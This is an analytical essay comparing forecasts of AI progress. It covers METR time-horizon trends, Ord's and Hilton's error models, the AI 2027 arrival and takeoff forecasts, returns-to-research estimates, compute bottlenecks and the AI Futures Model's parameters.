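The second premise comes from how people handle large projects. They divide the work into stages, remember what they have done, learn what they lack and regroup when something fails. Someone who can do all this for a year can probably do it for much longer. The AI Futures Project compares going from one-second tasks to one-day tasks with going from one-year tasks to 100,000-year tasks. Each is between sixteen and seventeen doublings, but the project expects the second to require far fewer new skills. Kokotajlo imagines plotting every skill at the task length where it first matters. He expects many skills at minutes and hours, few at months, and none beyond a few years. The rule that each doubling takes 10% less time is a rough formula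 for this decline in new skills.

Two objections weaken the third premise. First, many skills come in degrees, so an AI may plan half as well as a person, then 60% as well, and keep improving without ever reaching a last missing skill. Second, Hilton, drawing on Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on AI timelines, argues that an AI working on tasks twice as long gets feedback half as often, so training it should take about twice as much compute. The horizon would then grow in proportion to effective compute, so exponential growth in effective compute would produce exponential growth in the horizon.

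The AI Futures Project's own explanation for AI's short horizons fits Hilton's view quite well. The project says companies train AI mostly on very short tasks, because they can't have a model play a ten-hour video game a billion times. If AI's horizons are short because it lacks practice at long tasks, the next doubling should be harder than the last. The general-skills argument therefore holds only if AI can learn planning and error correction on short tasks and then apply them to long ones.

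Employers give applicants a week-long work trial and then hire them for years, which makes sense only because people who do well for a week tend to do well for longer. So far, AI can pass many work trials but can do far fewer of the jobs. It also does very well on short intelligence tests, whose results predict people's careers reasonably well but are a poor guide to an AI's economic value. Lifland and Jurkovic noted in their original forecast that the human pattern might not apply to AI, because AI had so far relied more on knowledge than on general reasoning.

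A day-long task in METR's suite is more like a work trial than a day in an actual job, which involves half-remembered conversations and unclear goals. An AI that could do a week of real work might well manage a year of it by chaining weeks together. But by the time it could do that week, its horizon on METR's tasks could be several months, so doublings would start getting easier at a much longer measured horizon than the intuition about real work suggests. This might happen earliest inside AI companies, if few projects there last more than a year and engineers can divide most of them into short pieces.

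Hilton doubts that any skill lets people do projects of arbitrary length. He argues that a ten-million-year project is harder than ten separate million-year projects because someone has to combine ten very intricate results. He also parodies the argument by applying it to chess. By the same reasoning, once a program has mastered tactics, it should need fewer new skills to go from a rating of 3400 to 3500 than from 2400 to 2500, but chess has not worked out that way.

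Lifland rejected the comparison. A chess rating of 3400 is far beyond any person, but he regards an AI that can do million-year tasks as roughly equal to a top human with a lot of time. He said that going from one-million-year tasks to ten-million-year tasks is like raising a chess rating from 2799.99 to 2799.991, whereas going from one hour to ten is more like gaining 100 points. When he programs for ten hours instead of one, he often has to plan at a higher level, chase subtle bugs and keep correcting his mistakes. He can't think of any similar new skill he would need after the first million years.

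Both men were reporting intuitions, as Lifland acknowledged. But a longer task can be harder even if it needs no new skill. Suppose a two-month task consists of two one-month tasks in a row. An AI that completes 80% of one-month tasks would complete 64% of the two-month tasks, and to complete 80% of them it would have to complete 89% of one-month tasks. Whether such gains come faster and faster depends on how error rates change.

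### A chain of steps

The simplest model of error rates comes from the philosopher Toby Ord. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) treats a task as a chain of steps in which the chance of failure is the same at every step and any failure ends the attempt. Ord compares this with radioactive decay. An agent's 50% horizon is then its half-life, measured in the time a person would need for the task.

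If an agent gets each step right with probability p, it completes n steps with probability pⁿ. Setting pⁿ to one half gives the 50% horizon:

n = ln 0.5 / ln p.

| Success rate per step | 50% horizon, in steps | 80% horizon, in steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 7 | 2 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 22 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 223 |

The agent in the last row looks barely better than the one above it on any single step, but it can do tasks ten times as long. When errors are rare, the horizon is close to 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the horizon. The shape of the trend then depends on how long each successive halving takes. The next table uses this approximation and starts from an error rate of 10%.

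| Path of the error rate | What happens to the horizon |
|---|---|
| Halves every year | Doubles every year (exponential) |
| First halving takes a year, each later one 10% less time | Superexponential, infinite after ten years |
| Falls by one percentage point a year | Doubles after 5 years, again after 2.5 more, and so on; infinite after ten years |
| Falls towards a floor of 0.1% | Levels off near 693 steps |

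Steady gains in accuracy, measured in percentage points, therefore produce a sharper bend than the AI 2027 model assumed. This happens only if accuracy reaches 100%, and Hilton's objection to infinite horizons applies here too. Errors also take longer to find as they become rarer. At a success rate of 0.999 per step, an agent works through a thousand steps, on average, for every mistake it could learn from.

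In Ord's model, one bad step ends the attempt. Suppose instead that each step goes wrong 1% of the time and the agent notices and repairs a share c of its mistakes. The chance that a step ruins the task is then 0.01 × (1 − c). Without repairs, the horizon is 69 steps. It rises to 693 steps if the agent repairs 90% of its mistakes and about 6,900 if it repairs 99%, and it has no limit if the agent repairs them all. If c starts at zero and rises by ten percentage points a year, the horizon becomes infinite in the tenth year, even though the agent still makes mistakes at the same rate. This gives the general-skills argument a specific mechanism. The mechanism would fail if some mistakes always escaped notice, because c would never reach 1 and the horizon would stay finite.

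Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* applies this reasoning to software tasks whose results are easy to check. On such tasks an AI can keep trying, noticing its mistakes and fixing them, and according to the essay, horizons are already well into superexponential growth. On many other tasks, poor judgment and an inability to recognise mistakes still hold AI back. The restriction to easily checked tasks matters for AI 2027, where Lifland and Jurkovic counted working from a vague description, without ready-made tests, as a separate gap that AI must close. Horizons could rise rapidly on easily checked coding tasks while an AI that can replace a whole coding staff remains some way off.

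*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha et al., 2025) tested the assumption of a constant error rate by giving models the plan and all the facts needed for a long task, leaving only the execution. Accuracy per step fell as the task went on, partly because models made more mistakes when their own earlier mistakes were in the context. Larger models had the same weakness, but models that reason before answering largely overcame it. This modestly supports the general-skills argument, since one broad change in how models work removed an obstacle specific to long tasks. But when error rates rise within a task, a longer task is harder than the simple chain implies.

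Ord has since abandoned the constant rate, concluding in 2026 that an agent's risk of failure probably declines as a task goes on. He was responding to work by Hamilton, who fitted curves with a shape parameter κ that equals 1 when the risk is constant and is below 1 when the risk falls during the task. Hamilton's values were about 0.37 for people and between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models. In these curves, halving the risk throughout a task multiplies the horizon by 2^(1/κ), which is 2.2 at κ = 0.9 and 6.5 at κ = 0.37. If κ stays fixed, halving the risk at regular intervals still gives exponential growth. But if κ fell towards the human value from one generation of AI to the next, each halving would multiply the horizon by more than the last, and horizons would grow superexponentially until κ stopped falling.

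Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that horizon curves can't support Ord's new conclusion. If half of all tasks have a half-life of one hour and the other half have a half-life of sixteen hours, with constant risk in each, overall success is 73% on one-hour tasks, 36% on eight-hour tasks and 25% on sixteen-hour tasks. The first hour lowers success by 27 percentage points, while going from eight hours to sixteen lowers it by only 11. The risk seems to fall with time only because nearly all the successes on long tasks come from the easier kind.

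Running the same task more than once helps to separate the two explanations. If every task of a given length has a 50% chance of success, two independent runs both succeed a quarter of the time. If half the tasks are certain successes and half are hopeless, both runs succeed half the time. Zhao applied a version of this test to METR's records and could not establish for any model that the risk of failure falls as a task goes on. For five leading models in METR's earlier data release, the results instead suggest that the risk rises during at least part of the task. In the later release, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times. The test assumes, among other things, that separate runs are independent and that a long task behaves like a short one continued for longer. The risk could also appear to rise because human time is a loose measure of difficulty. So METR's records don't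 show the falling risk that Ord's revised view requires.

### The hardest subtask

Hilton's own model drops the assumption that all steps are equally difficult. A longer task has more subtasks, so it is more likely to contain a very hard one, and the model treats the hardest subtask as the difficulty of the whole. Give a task n_T random draws from some distribution of difficulty, and give the AI n_M draws from the same distribution. The AI succeeds if its highest draw beats the task's highest draw. Any of the n_M + n_T draws is equally likely to be the highest, so

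probability of success = n_M / (n_M + n_T).

Hilton assumes that n_T is proportional to the time the task takes a person. The 50% horizon is then the task length at which n_T equals n_M. The 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon in Hilton's model and about a third in Ord's. The models differ more on very long tasks. At ten times its 50% horizon, an agent succeeds one time in eleven in Hilton's model and about one time in a thousand in Ord's.

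Chess ratings use the same formula and rise with the logarithm of n_M. Doubling n_M doubles the horizon and adds about 120 rating points. An AI that gains 120 points a year therefore doubles its horizon every year, whether it starts at one hour or one century. Superexponential growth requires the rating gains to speed up. Every tenfold increase in the horizon takes 400 points. In Lifland's loose chess analogy, by contrast, going from one hour to ten takes about 100 points, and going from one million years to ten million takes a thousandth of a point.

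If n_T is proportional to task length, as Hilton's model assumes, the curve of success against the natural logarithm of length should have a slope coefficient of about 1. Hilton calculated the coefficient for fourteen AI models from METR's early data and got values from 0.71 for GPT-2 to 1.13 for a version of GPT-3.5, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 1.01. Most were slightly below 1, as he would expect if measured task times are a noisy guide to difficulty. These results support the assumption for tasks lasting up to several hours, but they don't show whether it holds for tasks lasting months or years. According to the general-skills argument, n_T grows more slowly than length at that scale because long projects repeat the same kinds of difficulty. If each doubling of length added only a fixed number of draws, steady rating gains would produce superexponential growth in horizons in Hilton's model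 too.

Ord liked the approach but thought it more natural to model an agent as facing the subtasks one after another, each with its own chance of success. His constant rate and Hilton's hardest subtask would then be two extreme cases. Hilton agreed that a better model would combine them, because Ord's version leaves out agents' recovery from small errors and his own leaves out failures at easier subtasks. But he doubted that the available data could support the extra parameters.

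### Mathematics as a challenge to Hilton's view

Hilton later set out his reasoning more fully, because AI's progress in mathematics had surprised him. He distinguishes the human time horizon that METR measures from an AI time horizon, which is roughly how much output an AI must produce to get one unit of feedback. He expects the AI horizon to grow in proportion to training inputs, which have grown exponentially. He assumes that the human horizon moves in step with the AI horizon, a link he calls speculative. If it does, human horizons should also grow exponentially unless AI speeds up its own development.

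Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, described AI's progress in mathematics as a tenfold increase each year in how long the problems it can solve would take a human mathematician. AI went from grade-school problems that take about five seconds to competition problems that take a minute, then ten minutes, and then to International Mathematical Olympiad problems that take about 100 minutes. The next step would have been problems that take about fifteen hours. Brown therefore expected AI to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven questions with a million-dollar reward, in 2028 at the earliest, and by his account the solution came much sooner. Hilton wrote that if a careful study confirmed this break in trend, it would be substantial evidence against his argument, especially the speculative link, and would change how soon he expects AI to surpass people in other fields.

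He has not drawn that conclusion yet, because the comparison has several weaknesses. AI companies may have spent far more computing power on the recent problems than on the earlier ones. Nobody can routinely solve Millennium problems, so the human time for them is hard to define. AI may also have sped up its own development, although Hilton doubts that this was a major factor. One commenter added that Brown's dates mix different success rates. AI reached about 83% accuracy on the one-minute problems in September 2024, the ten-minute problems that December and the Olympiad problems in July 2025, so the earlier trend was already much faster than tenfold a year.

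People also hear about the problems AI solves far more often than the ones it fails to solve. Under Hilton's model, an AI that attempts a hundred problems, each fifty times longer than its 50% horizon, should solve about two of them. Those two would be reported in the news, and anyone who estimated the AI's horizon from them would overstate it fiftyfold.

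## AI 2027's takeoff forecast and the returns to AI research

AI 2027's arrival model stops at the superhuman coder. The companion *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) starts there and does not use time horizons. It assumes that the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027 and estimates how long AI would then take to become superintelligent if computing power for training stayed fixed. The median estimate is about one year.

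### Human-only years divided by a speed-up

The first of four milestones is the superhuman coder, which leaves the choice of experiments to people. The second, a superhuman AI researcher, keeps the coder's 30-fold advantages in speed and numbers and also chooses experiments as skillfully as the company's best researcher. The third, a superintelligent AI researcher, leads that best researcher by twice as much as the best researcher leads the company's median one, measured in doublings of the value of their work. The last, artificial superintelligence, has a similar lead over the best human professionals at every cognitive task.

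For each gap between milestones, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate how many years human researchers would need without AI help or more chips. They then divide those years by the research speed-up, which rises as the work proceeds. Call the human-only time H and the speed-ups at the start and end of the gap a and b. If the speed-up grows exponentially with the share of the work completed, then

calendar time = H × (1/a − 1/b) / ln(b/a).

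| Gap | Human-only years (median) | Research speed-up, start to end | Simulated calendar time (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman researcher | 4, with a 15% chance of 0 | 5 to 25 | 0.3 years |
| Superhuman to superintelligent researcher | 19 | 25 to 250 | 0.3 years |
| Superintelligent researcher to superintelligence | 95 | 250 to 2,000 | 0.16 years |

The formula reproduces the simulated times for the second and third gaps, but it gives 0.4 years for the first because it leaves out the 15% chance that the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman researcher.

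Without AI's help, people would need 118 years to cross all three gaps. If AI sped up the research by a constant factor of 5, it would still take 24 years, so the one-year forecast requires the speed-up to keep growing long after the coder arrives. The median date for superintelligence is April 2028, with an 80% interval from June 2027 to beyond 2100. Much of that range comes from the last gap, where the interval for the human-only time runs from 2.4 years to a million years.

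The four-year estimate for the first gap is a judgement about what the superhuman coder might lack. If it lacks only suitable training exercises, people might supply them in two years. If the exercises need much more computing power, or if the gap is a scientific problem, Kokotajlo and Lifland guess five years.

The 19-year figure assumes diminishing returns, with each equal gain in ability requiring the same proportional increase in total research effort. Suppose ten years of research at the 2025 pace produce an AI as good as the company's median researcher, and five more produce the superhuman researcher. Total effort has then grown by half, from 10 years to 15. The next gap is twice as large, so total effort must grow by half twice more, to about 34 years, which takes another 19. If the earlier step had taken ten years instead of five, the next would take 60.

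### Where the speed-ups come from

A superhuman coder makes coding perhaps a hundred times faster, but experiments still take time on the chips. Kokotajlo and Lifland suggest that with abundant coding labour, the company could concentrate its chips on one project at a time, run smaller experiments, catch bugs before they waste a run and test more variables at once. Multiplying their guesses for each of these gives a combined gain of 5.8 times, and they settle on 5.

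The same multiplication for the superhuman researcher gives 417, which Kokotajlo and Lifland reject as too high. They prefer two survey-based estimates, 26 and 24. The first starts by assuming that every researcher works 30 times faster, and so has a thirtieth of the computing power per hour of thought. In a poll answered by six AI safety researchers, the median respondent expected to work 60% as fast with a tenth of the computing power. Kokotajlo and Lifland lower this to 40% for frontier research, extrapolate to a thirtieth and get a speed-up of about 7. The unadjusted median would have given about 14, and the lowest answer, 20%, about 3. Further factors for the researchers' numbers, skill and lack of diversity raise the speed-up from 7 to 26.

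Beyond the human range, the speed-ups depend on research taste. Kokotajlo and Lifland asked eight current or former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind how much faster a company would progress if everyone there were as good as its best researcher instead of its median one. The median answer was 6.25 times faster, with taste alone accounting for a factor of 3.25. Two steps of that size multiply the speed-up by about ten, from 25 to 250, and a further factor of eight takes it to 2,000. The method assumes that differences far above the best person are similar in scale to differences among people, which eight answers about existing staff can't establish.

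### When research speeds itself up

A growing speed-up doesn't guarantee acceleration, because the remaining discoveries also get harder. The returns to research, r, compare the two effects. Let S be the quality of AI software and E the research effort that goes into it. Economists commonly write the growth of S, up to a constant, as

dS/dt = E × S^(1−β),

where a larger β means that ideas get harder to find more quickly. Once AI does all the research, better software supplies more effort, so E rises as S^m. The growth rate of S is then proportional to S^(m−β), which increases over time only if m is greater than β.

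Rearranging the equation shows that S^β grows in step with total effort to date. Each doubling of total effort therefore doubles S 1/β times, and it doubles the research that the software can do m/β times. If software quality is measured by the research it can do, this second number is the return to research:

r = m/β.

The research speed-up is E relative to what people would supply unaided, so it doubles whenever E does. For that to happen, total effort must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling of the speed-up thus needs 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the doubling before, but AI now supplies effort twice as fast. The doubling ratio is

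2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1).

| r | Effort needed, relative to the previous doubling | Doubling ratio | Time for all doublings if the first takes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.19 | 0.59 | 2.5 years |
| 2 | 1.41 | 0.71 | 3.4 years |
| 1.2 | 1.78 | 0.89 | 9.2 years |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | no limit |
| 0.8 | 2.38 | 1.19 | no limit |

If each doubling takes 0.7 times as long as the one before, all the doublings together take 1/(1 − 0.7), or about 3.3, times as long as the first. If the first takes six months, all the later ones together take another fourteen. With returns to research of r = 0.8, the speed-up continues to rise, but the tenth doubling takes nearly five times as long as the first.

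Kokotajlo and Lifland calculate that their forecast implies an r of about 4. Going from the median researcher to the superhuman one increases total effort by half, or 0.58 doublings, and multiplies the speed-up by about five, or 2.3 doublings. The same calculation with their later median estimates gives an r of about 2.8 for the second gap in the table of milestones and 1.6 for the third. These returns correspond to doubling ratios between 0.6 and 0.8. AI 2027's takeoff is therefore more strongly superexponential than its arrival curve, which has a ratio of 0.9, although the takeoff ratios describe the research speed-up and the arrival ratio describes the time horizon.

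### What the two forecasts share

The 10% shortening of horizon doublings appears only in the arrival model. Replacing it with exponential growth would move the superhuman coder's arrival from 2027 or 2028 to a later year, and the takeoff forecast would start from that year with the same gaps and speed-ups. The later start would affect takeoff only indirectly, since the company would have more chips and fewer easy discoveries left by then.

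Both forecasts use the superhuman coder's research speed-up, but with different values. In the arrival model, it sets the pace of research at the end of the approach to the superhuman coder. In the takeoff forecast, it sets the pace at the start of takeoff. The takeoff forecast uses a speed-up of 5. Lifland and Jurkovic drew on that forecast for their estimates, but their medians are 8.5 and 5.5, respectively.

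Raising the coder's speed-up from 5 to 8.5 makes little difference. On the medians used earlier for Lifland's arrival model, it brings arrival forward by five months if horizons grow exponentially and by about two if they grow superexponentially. It also shortens the first takeoff gap from 4.8 months to 3.5. Without any help from AI, the exponential path to the superhuman coder lengthens from 50 months to 77, while takeoff lengthens from about a year to more than a century.

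A larger speed-up at the coder stage therefore makes arrival earlier and takeoff shorter. In Tom Davidson's 2023 *Takeoff speeds report*, by contrast, a faster takeoff means a later arrival if the training needed for human-level AI is fixed, because earlier systems have done less to speed up research. The two claims are compatible because they measure takeoff from different points. Davidson mainly measures it from when AI could automate 20% of cognitive tasks, so his takeoff period includes the help from weaker systems and is longer because it starts earlier. AI 2027 starts measuring takeoff after that help.

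The estimate of that early help was also one of the less stable parts of the forecast. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) attributes much of the successor model's later arrival date to smaller predicted speed-ups before full coding automation.

### A model built on measured returns

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, estimate takeoff from the returns to research instead of from milestones. Their simulation begins when AI can replace every researcher at a company with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. Computing power then stays constant. Four quantities vary between runs:

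- The initial speed-up of software research ranges from 2 to 32, with a median of 8.
- The returns to research, r, range from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2.
- The room left for software improvement is equivalent to between 6 and 16 years of recent AI progress.
- Doubling the number of parallel researchers doubles the pace of research between 0.15 and 0.6 times.

Davidson and Houlden start from an estimate of r by the research organisation Epoch AI, which found that training efficiency in image recognition doubled 1.4 times for each doubling of research input. They then make five adjustments to this estimate.

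| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| More efficient training also produces more capable models | 2.8 |
| Techniques applied after the main training run add further gains | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments no longer grows | 3 |
| Researchers lose the easy gains that come with each new scale of hardware | 1.7 |
| Returns worsen as software improves before full automation | 1.2 |

The final figure is close to the first only because the upward and downward adjustments nearly cancel. Each adjustment is partly a guess, and stopping after the second would have given an r of 4, which is what Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast implies. They argue that Davidson should more than double r for more capable models, because better algorithms can reach abilities that older ones would never reach with any amount of computing power. For example, they say that Magnus Carlsen could study chess for billions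 of years and still not match the best programs.

In Davidson and Houlden's model, r also falls as software approaches its limits. At the median values, it drops below 1 after software has covered a sixth of the distance to those limits, a roughly 70-fold gain in training efficiency. Progress speeds up until then and slows afterwards.

In 57% of the simulations, at least three years' worth of AI progress at recent rates happens within one year, and in 18% at least ten years' worth does. These shares are close to what the initial speed-up would produce if the pace then stayed constant. Half of recent progress came from software and half from computing power, so with fixed chips, software must improve six times as fast as before to fit three years of progress into one, and 20 times as fast to fit ten. Given the range for the initial speed-up, about 60% of the simulations start above six times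 and about 17% start above 20.

Acceleration matters more when progress is compressed into a shorter period. Ten years of progress in four months requires software to improve 60 times as fast as before. No run starts near that speed, but 12% reach it. A forecast of a very abrupt takeoff therefore depends on r staying above 1 for some time, whereas a forecast of several years' progress in one year depends mainly on a large initial speed-up. Davidson and Houlden put AI 2027 towards the aggressive end of their range, with roughly a 20% chance of a takeoff faster than its median.

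### Separating better AI from more AI

Using a single r assumes that a smarter AI is equivalent to a larger number of ordinary ones. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that this implies enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli instead divides research into tasks that are poor substitutes for one another. Capability is the share of those tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is how much research AI produces per unit of computing power on the tasks it can do.

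If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people eventually hold everything up. If only capability improves, a fixed stock of chips has to cover more tasks without supplying any more labour. Progress keeps accelerating on fixed chips only if each has a return above 1:

efficiency return = efficiency growth / growth of research input

capability return = k × s × horizon growth / ((1 − σ) × growth of research input)

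The share of horizon growth that comes from software is s. The elasticity σ measures how easily one research task can replace another, and k describes how quickly the amount of work falls as tasks get longer. Growth rates use natural logarithms, so 0.69 means one doubling a year.

| Input | Baseline | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency growth | 0.92 | 0.42–2.02 |
| Growth of research input (staff) | 0.86 | 0.64–1.15 |
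| Horizon growth | 1.93 | 1.57–2.36 |
| Software's share of horizon growth, s | 0.46 | 0.31–0.71 |
| Task-length index, k | 1.31 | 0.52–1.87 |
| Substitution between tasks, σ | 0.61 | 0–0.83 |

At the baseline, the efficiency return is 1.07 and the capability return is 3.45. Of the takeoff models discussed here, only this one uses METR's trend directly. A longer horizon lets AI do longer research tasks, and with k at 1.31, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that people still have to do. The estimate of k is fragile because it rests on the fifteen METR tasks with measured human times above four hours. Lowering the cutoff to one hour reduces k to 0.52, though the capability return would still be about 1.4.

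Even so, the horizon trend hardly affects the result. Acceleration is sustained in the 49% of 200,000 simulations where both returns exceed 1. Only efficiency falls short in 37%, only capability in 7%, and both in 7%. If superexponential horizon growth meant that capability never fell short, the share with sustained acceleration would rise only to 56%, because efficiency would still fall short in the rest. Knowing the exact rate of efficiency growth would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, compared with almost none for horizon growth. The four estimates of efficiency growth that Tadepalli combines range from 0.09 to 1.17 a year.

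Tadepalli warns against reading 49% as the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the ranges only span published estimates based on noisy data. In the model, AI never takes over all research, and superhuman research taste counts only as greater efficiency. The model therefore can't be used to test Kokotajlo and Lifland's later speed-ups, which come mostly from such taste. But it does give a reason to doubt that horizon growth, however steep, would be enough for a fast takeoff.

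Other estimates fall on both sides of 1. Tadepalli cites Ho and Whitfill's estimate of 1.89 for language models, which would make each doubling of the speed-up take 28% less time than the last. Tadepalli also cites an estimate of 0.83 for computer chess by Erdil and colleagues, which would make each doubling take 15% longer than the last.

### Whether chips hold research back

Researchers test ideas by running experiments, and a million AI researchers with the same chips can't run many more of them than a thousand people could. How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power. If L is labour, C is computing power, both have equal weight and the elasticity is e, a standard formula for research output is

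output = (½L^ρ + ½C^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/e.

Suppose AI multiplies labour by 900, as in Davidson and Houlden's starting point, while computing power stays the same. With an elasticity of 2.58, output rises about 300-fold. As the elasticity approaches 1, the gain approaches 30-fold. At 0.5, output doubles, and at zero, it doesn't rise.

Whitfill and Wu's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?* (2025), as Tadepalli reports, estimates an elasticity of substitution between computing and labour of 2.58 if all research computing counts as the input. At that value, AI labour could largely make up for missing chips. The estimate falls to −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero, if the input is experiments at the scale of the largest models, in which case extra labour would achieve nothing without more chips.

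Any elasticity below 1 also caps what labour can add. As AI labour grows, m and r both shrink towards zero, so takeoff could begin with r above 1 and still stall. A low elasticity would also weaken the arrival forecast by reducing the superhuman coder's research speed-up, but it would not affect the 10% rule.

Davidson and Houlden assume an elasticity of exactly 1 and call this an important assumption. One of their arguments bears on the pessimistic estimate. They argue that companies have acquired far more computing power over the years, but their largest training runs have grown too, so they can't run more experiments at that scale than before. Software has therefore already improved without an increase in the number of large experiments. However, each generation of experiments was larger than the last, and with fixed chips, computing power and experiment size would both stop growing. Davidson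 and Houlden's downward adjustments to r, from 4 to 3 and then to 1.7, allow for both changes.

Kokotajlo and Lifland had answered an earlier version of the objection, which Erdil and Barnett made in an essay for Epoch AI. Erdil and Barnett argued that r is probably near or below 1 once one accounts for experiments and data, and that software efficiency would improve less than tenfold before the acceleration ended. Kokotajlo and Lifland agree that experiments and data matter, but their own estimates of r are higher and they expect it to stay well above 1. Some critics also say that any research task AI can't speed up will limit the overall pace. Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that AI can also choose better experiments, and that sufficiently well-chosen ones could more than double the pace of progress even if implementation took half of researchers' time and AI didn't speed it up.

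In the formula above, better taste works like an increase in C, because each hour on the chips yields more knowledge, so it would raise output even at an elasticity of zero. This is a good answer to the claim that a fixed supply of chips must stop a takeoff, but it makes the forecast depend heavily on how far taste can improve. The 250-fold and 2,000-fold speed-ups require AI to learn many times more from each experiment than the best people do, and estimates of how human researchers have used their chips can't show whether that is possible.

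## The AI Futures Model: one parameter traced to both outputs

AI 2027 used separate models to forecast arrival and takeoff, so nobody could see how changing an assumption about time horizons would move the date of superintelligence. The AI Futures Model of December 2025 runs one simulation from the present to superintelligence. Its difficulty factor sets how much effective compute each doubling of the time horizon needs relative to the last. Changing this factor moves the Automated Coder's arrival by years or even decades. It also changes the length of takeoff, but by much less, and mostly by changing when takeoff starts.

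### From a time horizon to a schedule of automation

Brendan Halstead, one of the model's builders, explained in the discussion under *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* that the time horizon serves a single purpose in the model. It sets the amount of effective compute that an Automated Coder requires. The calculation runs as follows:

1. The model estimates how fast effective compute would grow if people did all the research without AI. It uses this to convert METR's trend from horizon by release date into horizon by effective compute.
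2. It extends the converted trend until the horizon is long enough for an Automated Coder. The difficulty factor makes each doubling on the way cheaper or dearer than the last.
3. It fits an S-shaped curve for the share of coding work that AI can do at each level of effective compute. The curve has to reach 100% at the level found in step 2, and it has to agree with an estimate of how much AI speeds up coding today.
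4. It simulates research over time. Coding by AI speeds up research, which improves software and so raises effective compute, which lets AI do more of the coding.

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, summarised the equations behind the fourth step after talking to the builders. With S for software efficiency, they are

research effort = research taste × experiment throughput

dS/dt = research effort × S^(1−β)

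effective compute = training compute × S.

Experiment throughput combines coding labour with the computing power available for experiments. As before, β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The table gives median or default values from Kwa's summary and the forecasters' own posts, with substitution parameters converted to elasticities.

| Input | Value |
|---|---|
| Present doubling time of the horizon | 5.5 months |
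| Horizon that an Automated Coder needs | 3 years (Kokotajlo), 125 years (Lifland) |
| Ceiling of the coding-automation curve | 105% |
| Elasticity of substitution between coding tasks | 0.33 |
| Exponent on parallel coding labour | 0.5 |
| Elasticity between coding labour and experiment computing | 0.87 |
| Exponent on experiment computing | 0.65 |
| Research taste of a one-in-a-thousand researcher | 3.7 times the median researcher's |

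The median estimate of the difficulty factor is below 1, so horizons grow superexponentially with effective compute. The exponent of 0.5 on the number of coders means that a hundred times as many coders achieve as much as the original team working ten times as fast. The elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is below 1, which limits how much labour alone can speed up research. The forecasters are very unsure of this limit, and their 90% interval for the pace of research with unlimited coding labour is 2 to 201 times the normal pace.

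The ceiling of 105% lets the curve reach 100% at a finite level of effective compute. If the ceiling were exactly 100%, the curve would approach full automation but never reach it, so an Automated Coder would never arrive in the model.

The curve has to pass through both today's estimate and the Automated Coder's requirement, so a higher requirement also makes it flatter. Suppose AI does 35% of coding work today. If full automation requires 10,000 times as much effective compute, AI does 80% of the work after the first hundredfold increase. If it requires 100 million times as much, AI does only 58% after the same increase. Raising the difficulty factor therefore delays the Automated Coder in two ways, because it requires more effective compute and AI helps less with research in the meantime. The factor represents only inherent superexponentiality, but part of its effect on the date comes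 through the research speed-up.

### How far the factor moves arrival

With Kokotajlo's parameters, the model's median arrival date for the Automated Coder is in 2029. When he switched to a pure exponential and changed nothing else, the median moved to 2034.

A simplified calculation shows how a gap of this size arises. It assumes that AI had an 80% horizon of half an hour at the start of 2026. One unit of effective compute growth is the amount needed to double the horizon today. In the fourth column, effective compute grows by one unit every 5.5 months. In the last column, that growth rate halves after five years. Neither column includes any extra help from AI.

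| Required horizon | Difficulty factor | Units of effective compute needed | Months at a steady pace | Months if the pace halves after five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 1 | 13.6 | 75 | 89 |
| 3 years | 0.9 | 7.6 | 42 | 42 |
| 125 years | 1 | 18.9 | 104 | 148 |
| 125 years | 0.9 | 8.6 | 48 | 48 |

If inputs grow at a steady pace, a factor of 0.9 leads to Kokotajlo's required horizon almost three years sooner than exponential growth would, and to Lifland's almost five years sooner. A slowdown in input growth widens both gaps, because the superexponential paths reach the required horizons before it begins. When the slowdown starts, the exponential path to a 125-year horizon still has eight doublings left, and each then takes eleven months.

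*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) shows how large this second effect could be without any inherent superexponentiality. In its model, software progress comes from investment in computing power, and time horizons grow in proportion to the growth of computing. A trend that is exponential in effective compute can therefore bend downwards in calendar time when compute growth slows. Under OpenAI's own projection of its computing power, AI reaches a one-month 80% horizon seven years later than under a simple extrapolation. This is a pessimistic case by construction, because the assumption that software progress depends on computing investment also excludes a takeoff driven by software alone.

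The present doubling time matters about as much as the factor. Kokotajlo also tried a doubling time of roughly four months, the pace METR's trend has shown since 2024, and a pure exponential then reaches the Automated Coder in 2030. The simplified calculation also ends in 2030, since 13.6 doublings of four months each take 54 months. Someone who rejects inherent superexponentiality but expects the recent pace to continue would therefore forecast a date only a year later than his 2029.

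In December 2025 Kokotajlo did not expect the pace to continue. Companies had begun in 2024 to expand reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. They had started from a low base, and he thought growth would have to slow once it took up most of their training compute. He also leaned against treating the acceleration as a sign of superexponential growth, because scores on other benchmarks had also begun rising faster, and there is no theoretical reason to expect superexponential growth there. He still thought it plausible, though unlikely, that horizons were showing the upturn that comes a year or two before they become infinite.

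He was also unsure whether, for the 2034 date, he should have kept the horizon an Automated Coder needs at three years. On his reading of "horizon", an exponential trend never produces an AI that beats people at tasks of every length. Switching to an exponential therefore means adopting a different reading, which might change the horizon needed.

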